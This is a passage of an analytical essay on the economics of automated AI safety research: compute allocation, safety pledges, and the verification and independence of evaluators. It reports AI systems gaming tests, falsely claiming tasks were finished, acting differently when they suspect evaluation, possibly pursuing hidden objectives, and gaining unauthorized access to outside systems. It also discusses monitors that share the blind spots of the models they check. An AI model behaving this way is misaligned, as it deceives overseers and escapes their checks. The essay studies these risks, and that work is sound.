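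The abundance argument is most convincing for a company that wants its model to pass a fixed set of tests, because the company might run out of useful things to try. A whole field is less likely to run out, because answering one question usually raises others.

Jones assumes instead that some of the risk remains however much anyone spends. If research could remove only half of the initial 10 percent, the lab would leave a total risk of 6 percent at $10 billion a unit and 5.01 percent at $100 million. The best totals for society would be 5.01 and 5.0001 percent. At the lower price the two totals are almost equal only because both include the 5 points that research can't remove. Leaving the decision to the lab costs as much as it would if research could remove all the risk.

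Customers could also close the gap. Suppose each unit of research adds $500 million to the lab's profit because it improves the product. If a unit costs $10 billion, that profit lowers the remaining risk only from 1 to 0.95 percent. At $1 billion, it halves the lab's net cost and so lowers the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Below $500 million, the lab makes money on every unit and keeps doing research as long as customers pay for the improvement. Cheap research therefore helps most where a commercial motive already exists, and that motive is probably weak for work such as detecting concealed objectives.

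### When automation also makes AI more dangerous

Automation could also raise the initial risk, *h*, because the same agents can make models more capable. Suppose the price of a unit of safety research halves to $5 billion while the initial risk quadruples to 40 percent. If each unit removes the same fraction of the risk, the lab now buys 4.4 units instead of 2.3, and the remaining risk falls from 1 to 0.5 percent. The remaining risk, *c*/(φ·*L*), doesn't depend on *h*, so the lab offsets all of the added risk.

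This works only if the lab can get the extra knowledge in time. Offsetting a fourfold increase in danger takes 1.4 units of knowledge, or about 16 months at the pace in Gan's scenario. If the more dangerous models arrived before the lab had learned anything new, the risk would rise from 1 to 4 percent.

The risk can rise even without a delay if research gets harder as it goes on. The lab then leaves a risk of √(*h*·*c*/(φ·*L*)), which rises whenever the initial danger grows by a larger factor than the price falls. In this example, the risk would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 percent.

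Labs also help determine how dangerous their models are. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. They use three numbers:

- *α* measures how much safety improves with more computing power.
- *β* measures how much performance improves with more computing power, and isn't the *β* in Tsoy's model.
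- *θ* measures how much harder better performance makes it to keep a system safe.

If two developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and less likely when *θ* is smaller.

For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and a developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. It then quadruples the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If *θ* is 1.5, the chance of disaster rises to about 13.6 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, it falls to about 7.3 percent. Nobody knows the value of *θ* for frontier models.

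The effect also depends on who gets the cheap computing. Jensen and colleagues find that if only one developer gets it, and the price is low enough, the chance of disaster falls toward zero. The competitor can hardly keep up, so the favored developer can concentrate on safety. But a small advantage can raise the chance of disaster, because the race is still close.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources lowers the risk until the number of firms reaches a threshold, and raises it beyond that. The threshold is the number of firms at which achieving AGI stops being worthwhile for a firm on average. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and also giving them support that lets them pursue both safety and capability. Faster safety research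 alone might not stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms may both keep racing even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

Better technology can do harm in other settings with public goods too. Hattori (2005), in *Is Technological Progress Pareto-Improving for a World with Global Public Goods?*, shows that progress can leave every country worse off if private goods are substitutes for the public good, but benefits every country if the two are close complements.

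Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more optimistic in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that if dangerous technology already exists, halting progress isn't safe, and faster progress can lower the total risk over time by bringing solutions sooner and making society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. A richer lab also has more to lose. In the example where each unit removes the same fraction of the risk, a lab whose stake grew from $1 trillion to $4 trillion would leave a quarter as much risk as before at any given price.

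### Which gap closes

The following table shows what happens under each assumption when the price of research falls from $10 billion to $100 million a unit and the initial risk stays at 10 percent.

| Assumption | Risk the lab leaves | Risk best for society | Cost of leaving it to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit removes the same fraction of the risk | 1% → 0.01% | 0.01% → 0.0001% | $944 billion → $9.4 billion |
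| Research gets harder (*h*/*S*) | 3.2% → 0.32% | 0.32% → 0.032% | $2.6 trillion → $256 billion |
| The lab has only $50 billion at stake | 10% → 0.2% | 0.01% → 0.0001% | $9.9 trillion → $199 billion |
| Checking adds $1 billion a unit | 1.1% → 0.11% | 0.011% → 0.0011% | $1.04 trillion → $104 billion |
| Research can't remove half of the risk | 6% → 5.01% | 5.01% → 5.0001% | $944 billion → $9.4 billion |
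| Only six units of research exist | 1% → 0.025% | 0.025% → 0.025% | $938 billion → $0 |

If closing the gap means making the cost to society much smaller, a large enough fall in price does this under every assumption in the table. The risk also falls at least tenfold, except where research can remove at most half of it. If closing the gap means that the lab does as much research as society would want, a fall in price achieves this only under the last assumption, although customers could also bring it about for research that improves the product. Neither kind of progress is certain if automation also makes AI more dangerous.

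An outside funder might care most about what another dollar would achieve. A lab that buys any research stops when another dollar would save it $1 in expected losses, unless it runs out of useful research first. If the lab bears 1 percent of the loss, that dollar would save society $100, whether a unit of research costs $10 billion or $100 million. If each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the lower price cuts the cost of the research the lab leaves undone from $46 billion to $460 million.

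## Compute as the remaining cost, and who gives it up

AI agents can replace scarce specialists, but they run on chips, and a lab that uses a chip for a safety experiment can't use it at the same time to serve a customer or train a stronger model. The value of the best alternative use is the chip's opportunity cost. Once agents do most of the work, this opportunity cost makes up most of the cost of safety research, apart from the cost of checking the results.

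### What an hour on a chip costs a lab

Suppose a project to detect concealed objectives needs 1 million chip-hours and would gain the lab $3.5 million. At a rental price of $1.90 an hour, the chips cost $1.9 million, so the lab goes ahead. But if the lab has more customers than it can serve, and each chip-hour would bring in $5 of sales, the project costs $5 million in lost sales and the lab turns it down.

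The two prices can differ only while the lab can't easily rent more chips. Anthropic seems to be in that position. According to passages of its prospectus that Gan cites, demand for its computing has historically exceeded capacity, and it buys most of its computing years ahead. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, over 20 times what it spent in all of 2023.

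Labs can still get more compute by outbidding other users. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share keeps growing, their supply of new compute will depend more on how fast the world can make chips.

Cheap agents also make chips more valuable. In the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, a lab with ten times the research labor gives up about 3.5 times as much capability progress when it moves a chip to safety research. Tadepalli argues that labs' growing demand for research chips is a reason for rules that restrict research compute.

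### Taking chips from customers

Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The model has a single lab, so it leaves out competition among labs. At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. As in Gan's model of racing labs, the lab finishes in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, but can't let customers lose more than a set amount of service or let any advance arrive more than 12 months late.

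Part of the danger builds up every month, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge reduces both parts by the same fraction, so the lab benefits for 16 more months from what it learns in month 2 but for only one more month from what it learns in month 17.

Suppose the lab raises safety research to 14.8 percent of its compute and takes all of the increase from customers. Customers lose 22 percent of the chips that serve them. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so they lose only 11.5 percent of that value, or about two months' worth. Safety knowledge accumulates 36 percent faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58 percent.

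The lab can do better at the same cost to customers by starting with more safety research and cutting back later:

| Share of compute for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gain, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% at the halfway point | 51% |

If development at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the plan in the last row cuts it to 14 percent. Customers lose less when the lab uses compute for safety early, because it has fewer chips then and its models are less useful. Early safety compute also protects against almost all of the danger.

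This advice is in tension with the abundance argument, because Gan's baseline keeps the yield of safety research constant while capability research speeds up. Raising safety research's compute relative to customers' over time could make sense only if that research became more than three times as productive during the period. Someone who expects agents to transform alignment research might well predict such a gain.

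### Taking chips from capability research

Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the endpoint by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, the exposure would matter more, and taking the point from customers would reduce the danger more than taking it from capability research.

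Customers lose something in this case too, because they get better models later and may also have to wait for more computing. At the endpoint, the lab no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can use those chips, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent. If the chips suit only training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less from a delay.

This table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety when safety already has 14.8 percent. Cumulative hazard is in the same unit as in Gan's model of racing labs, and service lost is a share of what customers would receive in the 18 months at full speed.

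| Where the point comes from | Fall in cumulative hazard | Service lost | Fall in hazard per 1% of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3% | 1.26% | 2.6% |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 4.1% | 2.11% | 1.9% |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 4.1% | 1.18% | 3.5% |

If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of compute after the endpoint, taking safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below that break-even point, the reverse is true.

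This threshold depends heavily on other assumptions. If capability research started with more than 64 percent of compute instead of 50, taking compute from it would do less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later, because losing one point from a larger share slows progress less. The same is true if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their service, since each further chip they give up hurts them more. If the value of the service grew with the fourth root of computing, the compute should come from research in both cases in the table, whereas if it grew with the three-quarters power, it should come from customers in both.

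All these results depend on the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan assumed the starting shares and how danger grows with capability. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends at the endpoint. If it continues, a fixed plan that takes the same 11.5 percent from customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The comparison between the two sources is less sensitive to assumptions about danger than the risk figures are. The threshold is 63.5 percent whether full speed carries a 75 or a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and it rises to only about 66 percent if the danger continues past the endpoint.

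### What one lab's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence of how a lab divides its compute, though it doesn't state the split. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and assesses it as a whole. Gan calculates from the financial statements that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent of spending in that half-year therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

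If nearly all of that was capability research, its share was above 64 percent, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research and not from customers who already get less than they want. The conclusion is tentative because free users and internal use could bring the true research share below 64 percent. Gan also cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. The model holds these shares fixed, but these estimates suggest that they can change a lot in a year.

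Anthropic could sell more computing than it does, so it presumably values a chip in research above the revenue the chip would earn from customers. Gan notes that this value includes staying ahead of rivals. That lead is worth much less to society than to Anthropic, because much of the gain comes at the rivals' expense. Society may therefore lose less than the lab does when a chip moves from capability research to safety.

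The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety covers only one week and relies on best-effort labels. If three quarters of its compute went to research, safety would have received about 4.5 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in Gan's scenario. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort. No other frontier developer appears to publish a comparable figure.

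### Pledges and proposed minimums

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The amount was fixed, so it would not grow as OpenAI acquired more compute. According to You's analysis, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate, the entire pledge would have been less than 1 percent of its compute by 2026. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team before the four years were up, and it doesn't seem to have published how much of the promised compute it delivered.

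Others have proposed shares for the whole industry. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require labs to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping capability research at 15 percent of compute, and roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

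In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum contributor ptd (2026) calls for a commitment to devote 25 percent of compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The analogy is loose, and ptd concedes that the commitment wouldn't be enough.

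| Source | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% for superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by 2023, over four years |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third for safety and ethical use | Research and development budgets |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 25% for published safety research | All compute |
| ptd | 25% for safety, triggered by a capability score | Compute |
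| Larsen and Dean | At most 15% for capability research | All compute |
| Anthropic's estimate for one week of 2026 | About 6% for safety | Research compute |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. In Gan's starting split, the two kinds of research together use 55 percent of compute, so a third of research compute would be about 18 percent of the total. Budgets also include salaries, so a lab could spend a third of its budget on safety but use a much smaller share of its chips for it.

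A minimum for safety research alone also doesn't specify who gives up the chips. A lab that had to raise safety from 5 to 25 percent could take all 20 percentage points from customers and keep developing stronger models as fast as before. The 70 percent minimum for customers prevents this, because it leaves only 5 percent for everything else. By Gan's formulas, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would stretch the 18 months to about 33. The delay is only about 15 months because the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months.

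None of the industry-wide proposals is in force. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set aside any compute for safety research, as Gan points out, or settle whether that compute should be taken from customers or from capability research.

### When safety and capability work look alike

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chips and can often tell whether they are training a model or running one. The purpose of the training is much harder to determine. For example, training an agent to stop and ask when its instructions are unclear makes it less likely to do something its user would object to, but also makes it better at long tasks and therefore more useful for capability research.

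A minimum safety share gives labs a reason to exploit this overlap. A lab that needs to raise its share from 5 to 25 percent could relabel a fifth of its compute as safety research and change nothing else.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can separate capability research from other work exactly. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. Larsen and Dean similarly count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety.

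With such a definition, a cap on capability research would also limit much of the alignment work that improves products. Labs already have a commercial reason to do that work, so they might keep doing it under the cap. Work with little effect on capabilities, such as detecting concealed objectives, wouldn't count toward the cap, so labs would give up less capability research by doing it. The drawback is that some alignment research requires training capable models, and it would have to compete with capability research for the same 15 percent.

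Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check only whether a lab publishes the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. This is meant to avoid having to classify the work as safety or capability research, since a lab that used the compute for capability research would be giving the results to its rivals. The rule would also make safety methods available to everyone, but labs might resist it for competitive reasons. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

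In Gan's model, the overlap between safety and capabilities research matters more than how productive safety research is. Gan considers a regulator who must fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. If customers can use the freed chips after the endpoint, the regulator's best fixed rule may leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Learning whether safety work also advances capabilities would eliminate this added risk, but learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

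Correct labels don't help much if a lab can hide other work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see do what the lab reports and that the lab has no others. They also have to watch for research that a lab does through another company's AI service. Under the full version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) reallocation proposal, labs would log every job and publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they don't count as capability research. Dean and Larsen consider this basic system too easy to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if labs tried to evade the rules.

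## Who checks automated safety research, and who pays for the checking

An auditor who confirms that a lab spends a quarter of its compute on safety research still doesn't know whether the research is right. Other researchers can read all the papers if a safety team produces 30 a year, but nobody can if its agents produce 3,000. Trusted evaluation then becomes the scarce good. An evaluation is trusted when people outside the developer have good reason to believe its judgment of whether a safety result is sound. A lab's own staff may judge a result correctly, but a government deciding whether to rely on that result has little reason to take their word.

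### What gets past a checker

Suppose agents produce 1,000 safety results, of which 800 are sound. A checker rejects 10 percent of the sound results, so it accepts 720 of them. If it catches 90 percent of the 200 unsound results, it accepts the other 20. Then 20 of the 740 accepted results, or 2.7 percent, are unsound.

If the checker is another copy of the model that did the research, it may share that model's blind spots and catch only half of the unsound results. It would then accept 820 results, of which 100, or 12.2 percent, are unsound. Because this checker also approves more results, a lab that can't tell which ones are wrong might prefer it.

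| Checking | Sound results accepted | Unsound results accepted | Unsound share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| One checker that catches 90% | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| One checker that catches 50% | 720 | 100 | 12.2% |
| Two checkers that each catch 50% and make unrelated mistakes | 648 | 50 | 7.2% |
| Two checkers that each catch 50% and make the same mistakes | 720 | 100 | 12.2% |

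A lab deciding whether to release a model will usually rely on many results. If it relies on ten whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one is unsound is 24 percent with the checker that catches 90 percent of unsound results and 73 percent with the one that catches half.

Human experts might catch more errors, but they are slow. If an expert needs eight hours per result, checking 1,000 results costs $1.2 million at $150 an hour. Checking 10,000 would take 40 experts a year of full-time work, and the field may not have that many available.

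### How a false assurance can arise without sabotage

Some unsound results come from agents that game a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a problem that would remain even if no agent were secretly working against its developers.

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next one. Before a lab releases a new generation, someone has to produce an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated, so that if a lab gives 100 models a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming.

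Researchers can't safely give a new model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the new model. Nobody can check that judgment against a known answer, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways.

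Science has recovered from bad judgment before, but a lab that wrongly concludes a dangerous model is safe might not get a chance to correct the mistake. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their mistake didn't put anyone in danger in the meantime.

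Human researchers make such mistakes too. The paper gives five reasons why an agent's mistakes may be harder to find:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
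- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong about the same things.
- Agents produce so much research that it is hard to trace how the results depend on one another. Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry.
- The solution for a highly capable model may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it states its own uncertainty accurately. Suppose a lab initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not. It then gets ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1 percent.

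But suppose all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5 percent, about 50 times the 0.1 percent that holds if the theory is right. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that estimate.

This argument seems right about what could happen, but there is little evidence of how often it will. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and, in 29 percent of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These tests show that agents produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it, and the paper acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It suggests a more direct experiment, in which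 one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to look for them.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap." This gap limits how much of the agents' output anyone can safely rely on.

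The first AI products to catch on may have done so because their output was easy to check. A person can check a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. It takes much longer to check a month of an agent's research.

The model sorts work into four zones. The examples in this table apply the zones to alignment research:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
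|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: fixing a fault that a good benchmark measures | Runaway risk zone: showing that a capable model has no concealed objective |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: building a benchmark that experts accept | Pure tacit zone: sensing which research questions will matter in ten years |

The runaway risk zone is where labs are most likely to use research that nobody has verified. Suppose verifying a result costs $5 million and lowers the expected cost of a catastrophe by $200 million. A lab that bears 1 percent of the catastrophe's cost would spend $5 million to save itself $2 million, so it skips verification. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting risk to everyone else a "Trojan Horse" externality.

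Another worry is that automation could reduce the supply of people who can check research. Experts get their experience partly by doing routine work, and if agents take over that work, fewer beginners will become experts. A graduate student who would have spent two years running experiments might never learn to recognize a broken one. A shortage would take years to develop, so it matters less if the most important alignment research happens soon.

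The model assumes that verification depends mainly on human time, so it doesn't prove that checking will stay expensive. Under the model, using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two share blind spots. This is probably truer of some kinds of research than others.

### Why too little checking gets paid for

A published evaluation of a model is a public good. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $2 million and is worth $100,000 to each of 50 insurers, business customers and government agencies. Together they value it at $5 million, but none would buy it alone. If one did, the rest could read the results for free. An evaluator could sell the results privately, but then the public wouldn't see them.

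Buyers also have trouble judging an evaluation's quality. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market. A seller knows whether a car is good, but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer a price based on the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, the average car gets worse and the price falls further.

Suppose a careful evaluation is worth $3 million to a buyer and costs $2 million to produce. A careless one is worth nothing and costs $200,000. If half of the evaluations on offer are careful and buyers can't tell which ones are, they will pay at most $1.5 million. Careful evaluators lose money at that price and leave. Only careless ones remain, and once buyers realize this, they won't pay for an evaluation.

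Reputation can solve this problem for mechanics and restaurants, because customers soon learn who does bad work. It helps much less with evaluators of rare dangers. If one model in 100 is dangerous, an evaluator that approves every model without testing it will be right 99 percent of the time.

The most obvious buyer of an evaluation is the developer, which has the money and the data and can often use a favorable verdict. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees could lose its next contract by giving a harsh verdict. Even if it ignores that risk and does honest work, outsiders can't be sure that it did, so the evaluation is weaker evidence when the developer pays for it.

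### Who does the checking now

METR has the deepest known access to a frontier developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

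Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

The terms of access affect how much weight a favorable verdict deserves. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. For the later study of acceleration, METR saw far more but could publish less of it because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, so readers know that something is missing. Deeper access can therefore leave an evaluator better informed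 while giving the public less evidence to check.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

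The criticism about authority is the most convincing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. The evidence about independence is more mixed, because METR said publicly that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A government can pay for evaluation without relying on the labs. AISI is part of the UK's science department, so no developer can cut its budget. However, its tests help protect people everywhere, so other governments can leave the cost to British taxpayers.

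Relying on a few evaluators also means that one accident can interrupt much of the work. During an AISI cybersecurity test, agents with internet access acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It couldn't resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. The pause was sensible, but developers may have kept building models in the meantime.

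Philanthropy pays for much of the rest, and some of that money also comes from AI companies' success. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that employees of Anthropic gave 32 percent of its 2025 revenue and employees of OpenAI gave 6 percent, all as donations without conditions. Transluce says it had done no paid evaluations at that point and doesn't accept funding that gives a donor control over its findings. Its policy follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to publish their rules on conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk of bias, but Transluce might still lose that 38 percent of its revenue if it angered these donors.

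OpenAI brought in two organizations after its agents breached Hugging Face. One of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Stan argues that funding for independent scrutiny increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. If a scandal made their shares crash, evaluators could lose funding just when people most wanted an investigation.

Even evaluators who are independent of the labs may not earn everyone's trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people with expertise in AI risk have such ties, so excluding them would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

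### Models that suspect a test

An independent evaluator with good access can still reach a wrong verdict if a model behaves differently during a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

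A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally. Anthropic's own audit looked for cases where this suspicion changed what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the audit linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

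One informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, where the figure fell from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

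Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its scores substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

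An evaluator therefore has to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, because it can't correct for the problem by assuming that every score is too high. The developer usually holds the records of ordinary use, so access to them matters more and a cheap outside evaluation is less useful.

### Which checks also get cheaper

Agents can check research as well as produce it, so the shortage may be temporary if the price of checking falls along with the price of research. This is already partly true, but some kinds of checking are getting cheaper much faster than others.

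Formal proof is the most reliable kind of check. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, so it doesn't matter whether a person, an honest agent or a deceptive one wrote the proof. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks such tools as the strongest form of verification and a model's own opinion as one of the weakest. Proof could work well for some safeguards, for example to show that a program never lets an agent read a certain file. But someone has to check that the theorem describes the real system, and nobody has an adequate mathematical definition of "has no concealed objective".

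Replication works for experiments with a measured result. Repeating all 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's August experiment, at half an hour each on one chip, would cost only about $1,500 at a rental price of $1.90 an hour. This would expose many results that were due to chance, but not a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, because the same method would get the same score.

Replication also requires researchers to publish enough detail. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. None of the systems based on large language models had an externally validated check built into its research loop. The sample is small, and most of the systems are for computational research in general. It also covers public systems, so labs' internal systems may do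 better. Publishing the missing records would be cheap, and a funder could require it.

AI reviewers are most useful when there is far too much material for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

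The search was this broad because an earlier one had failed. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff noticed the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident among them, so METR's involvement helped without METR having to read anything. The broader search found no other cases as serious, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior, so it could have missed problems Claude doesn't recognize.

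A lab can measure some of an AI reviewer's blind spots by planting known flaws among its results. If the lab plants 100 and the reviewer finds 50, the reviewer probably misses about half of the real flaws of the same kind. Using AI reviewers from several developers would also help, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Neither method covers flaws that no person has thought of and no model notices.

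Combining the evidence into an overall safety assessment is the hardest step to make cheaper. Researchers have proposed splitting a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a question until they reach a point that a person can settle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objects that some of the easier judgments will still need experts, and that existing methods for combining the answers don't account for shared assumptions.

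The paper suggests that an agent could instead condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to check. To test the condensed version, researchers would see how well another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but if the original papers all contained the same mistake, an accurate summary would repeat it.

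## Talent, reputation and regulation as motives when research is automated

A lab needs a motive to do safety research, even where people can check the work. Besides customers' demand for reliable products and the fear of lawsuits, a lab may fund alignment research to attract staff, earn outsiders' trust or satisfy regulators. These three motives matter most for work that no customer would pay for, and automation affects each of them differently.

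### Research freedom as part of pay

People often accept a lower wage for a job they like better. Economists call the difference in pay a compensating differential. Scientists may accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own projects and publish the results.

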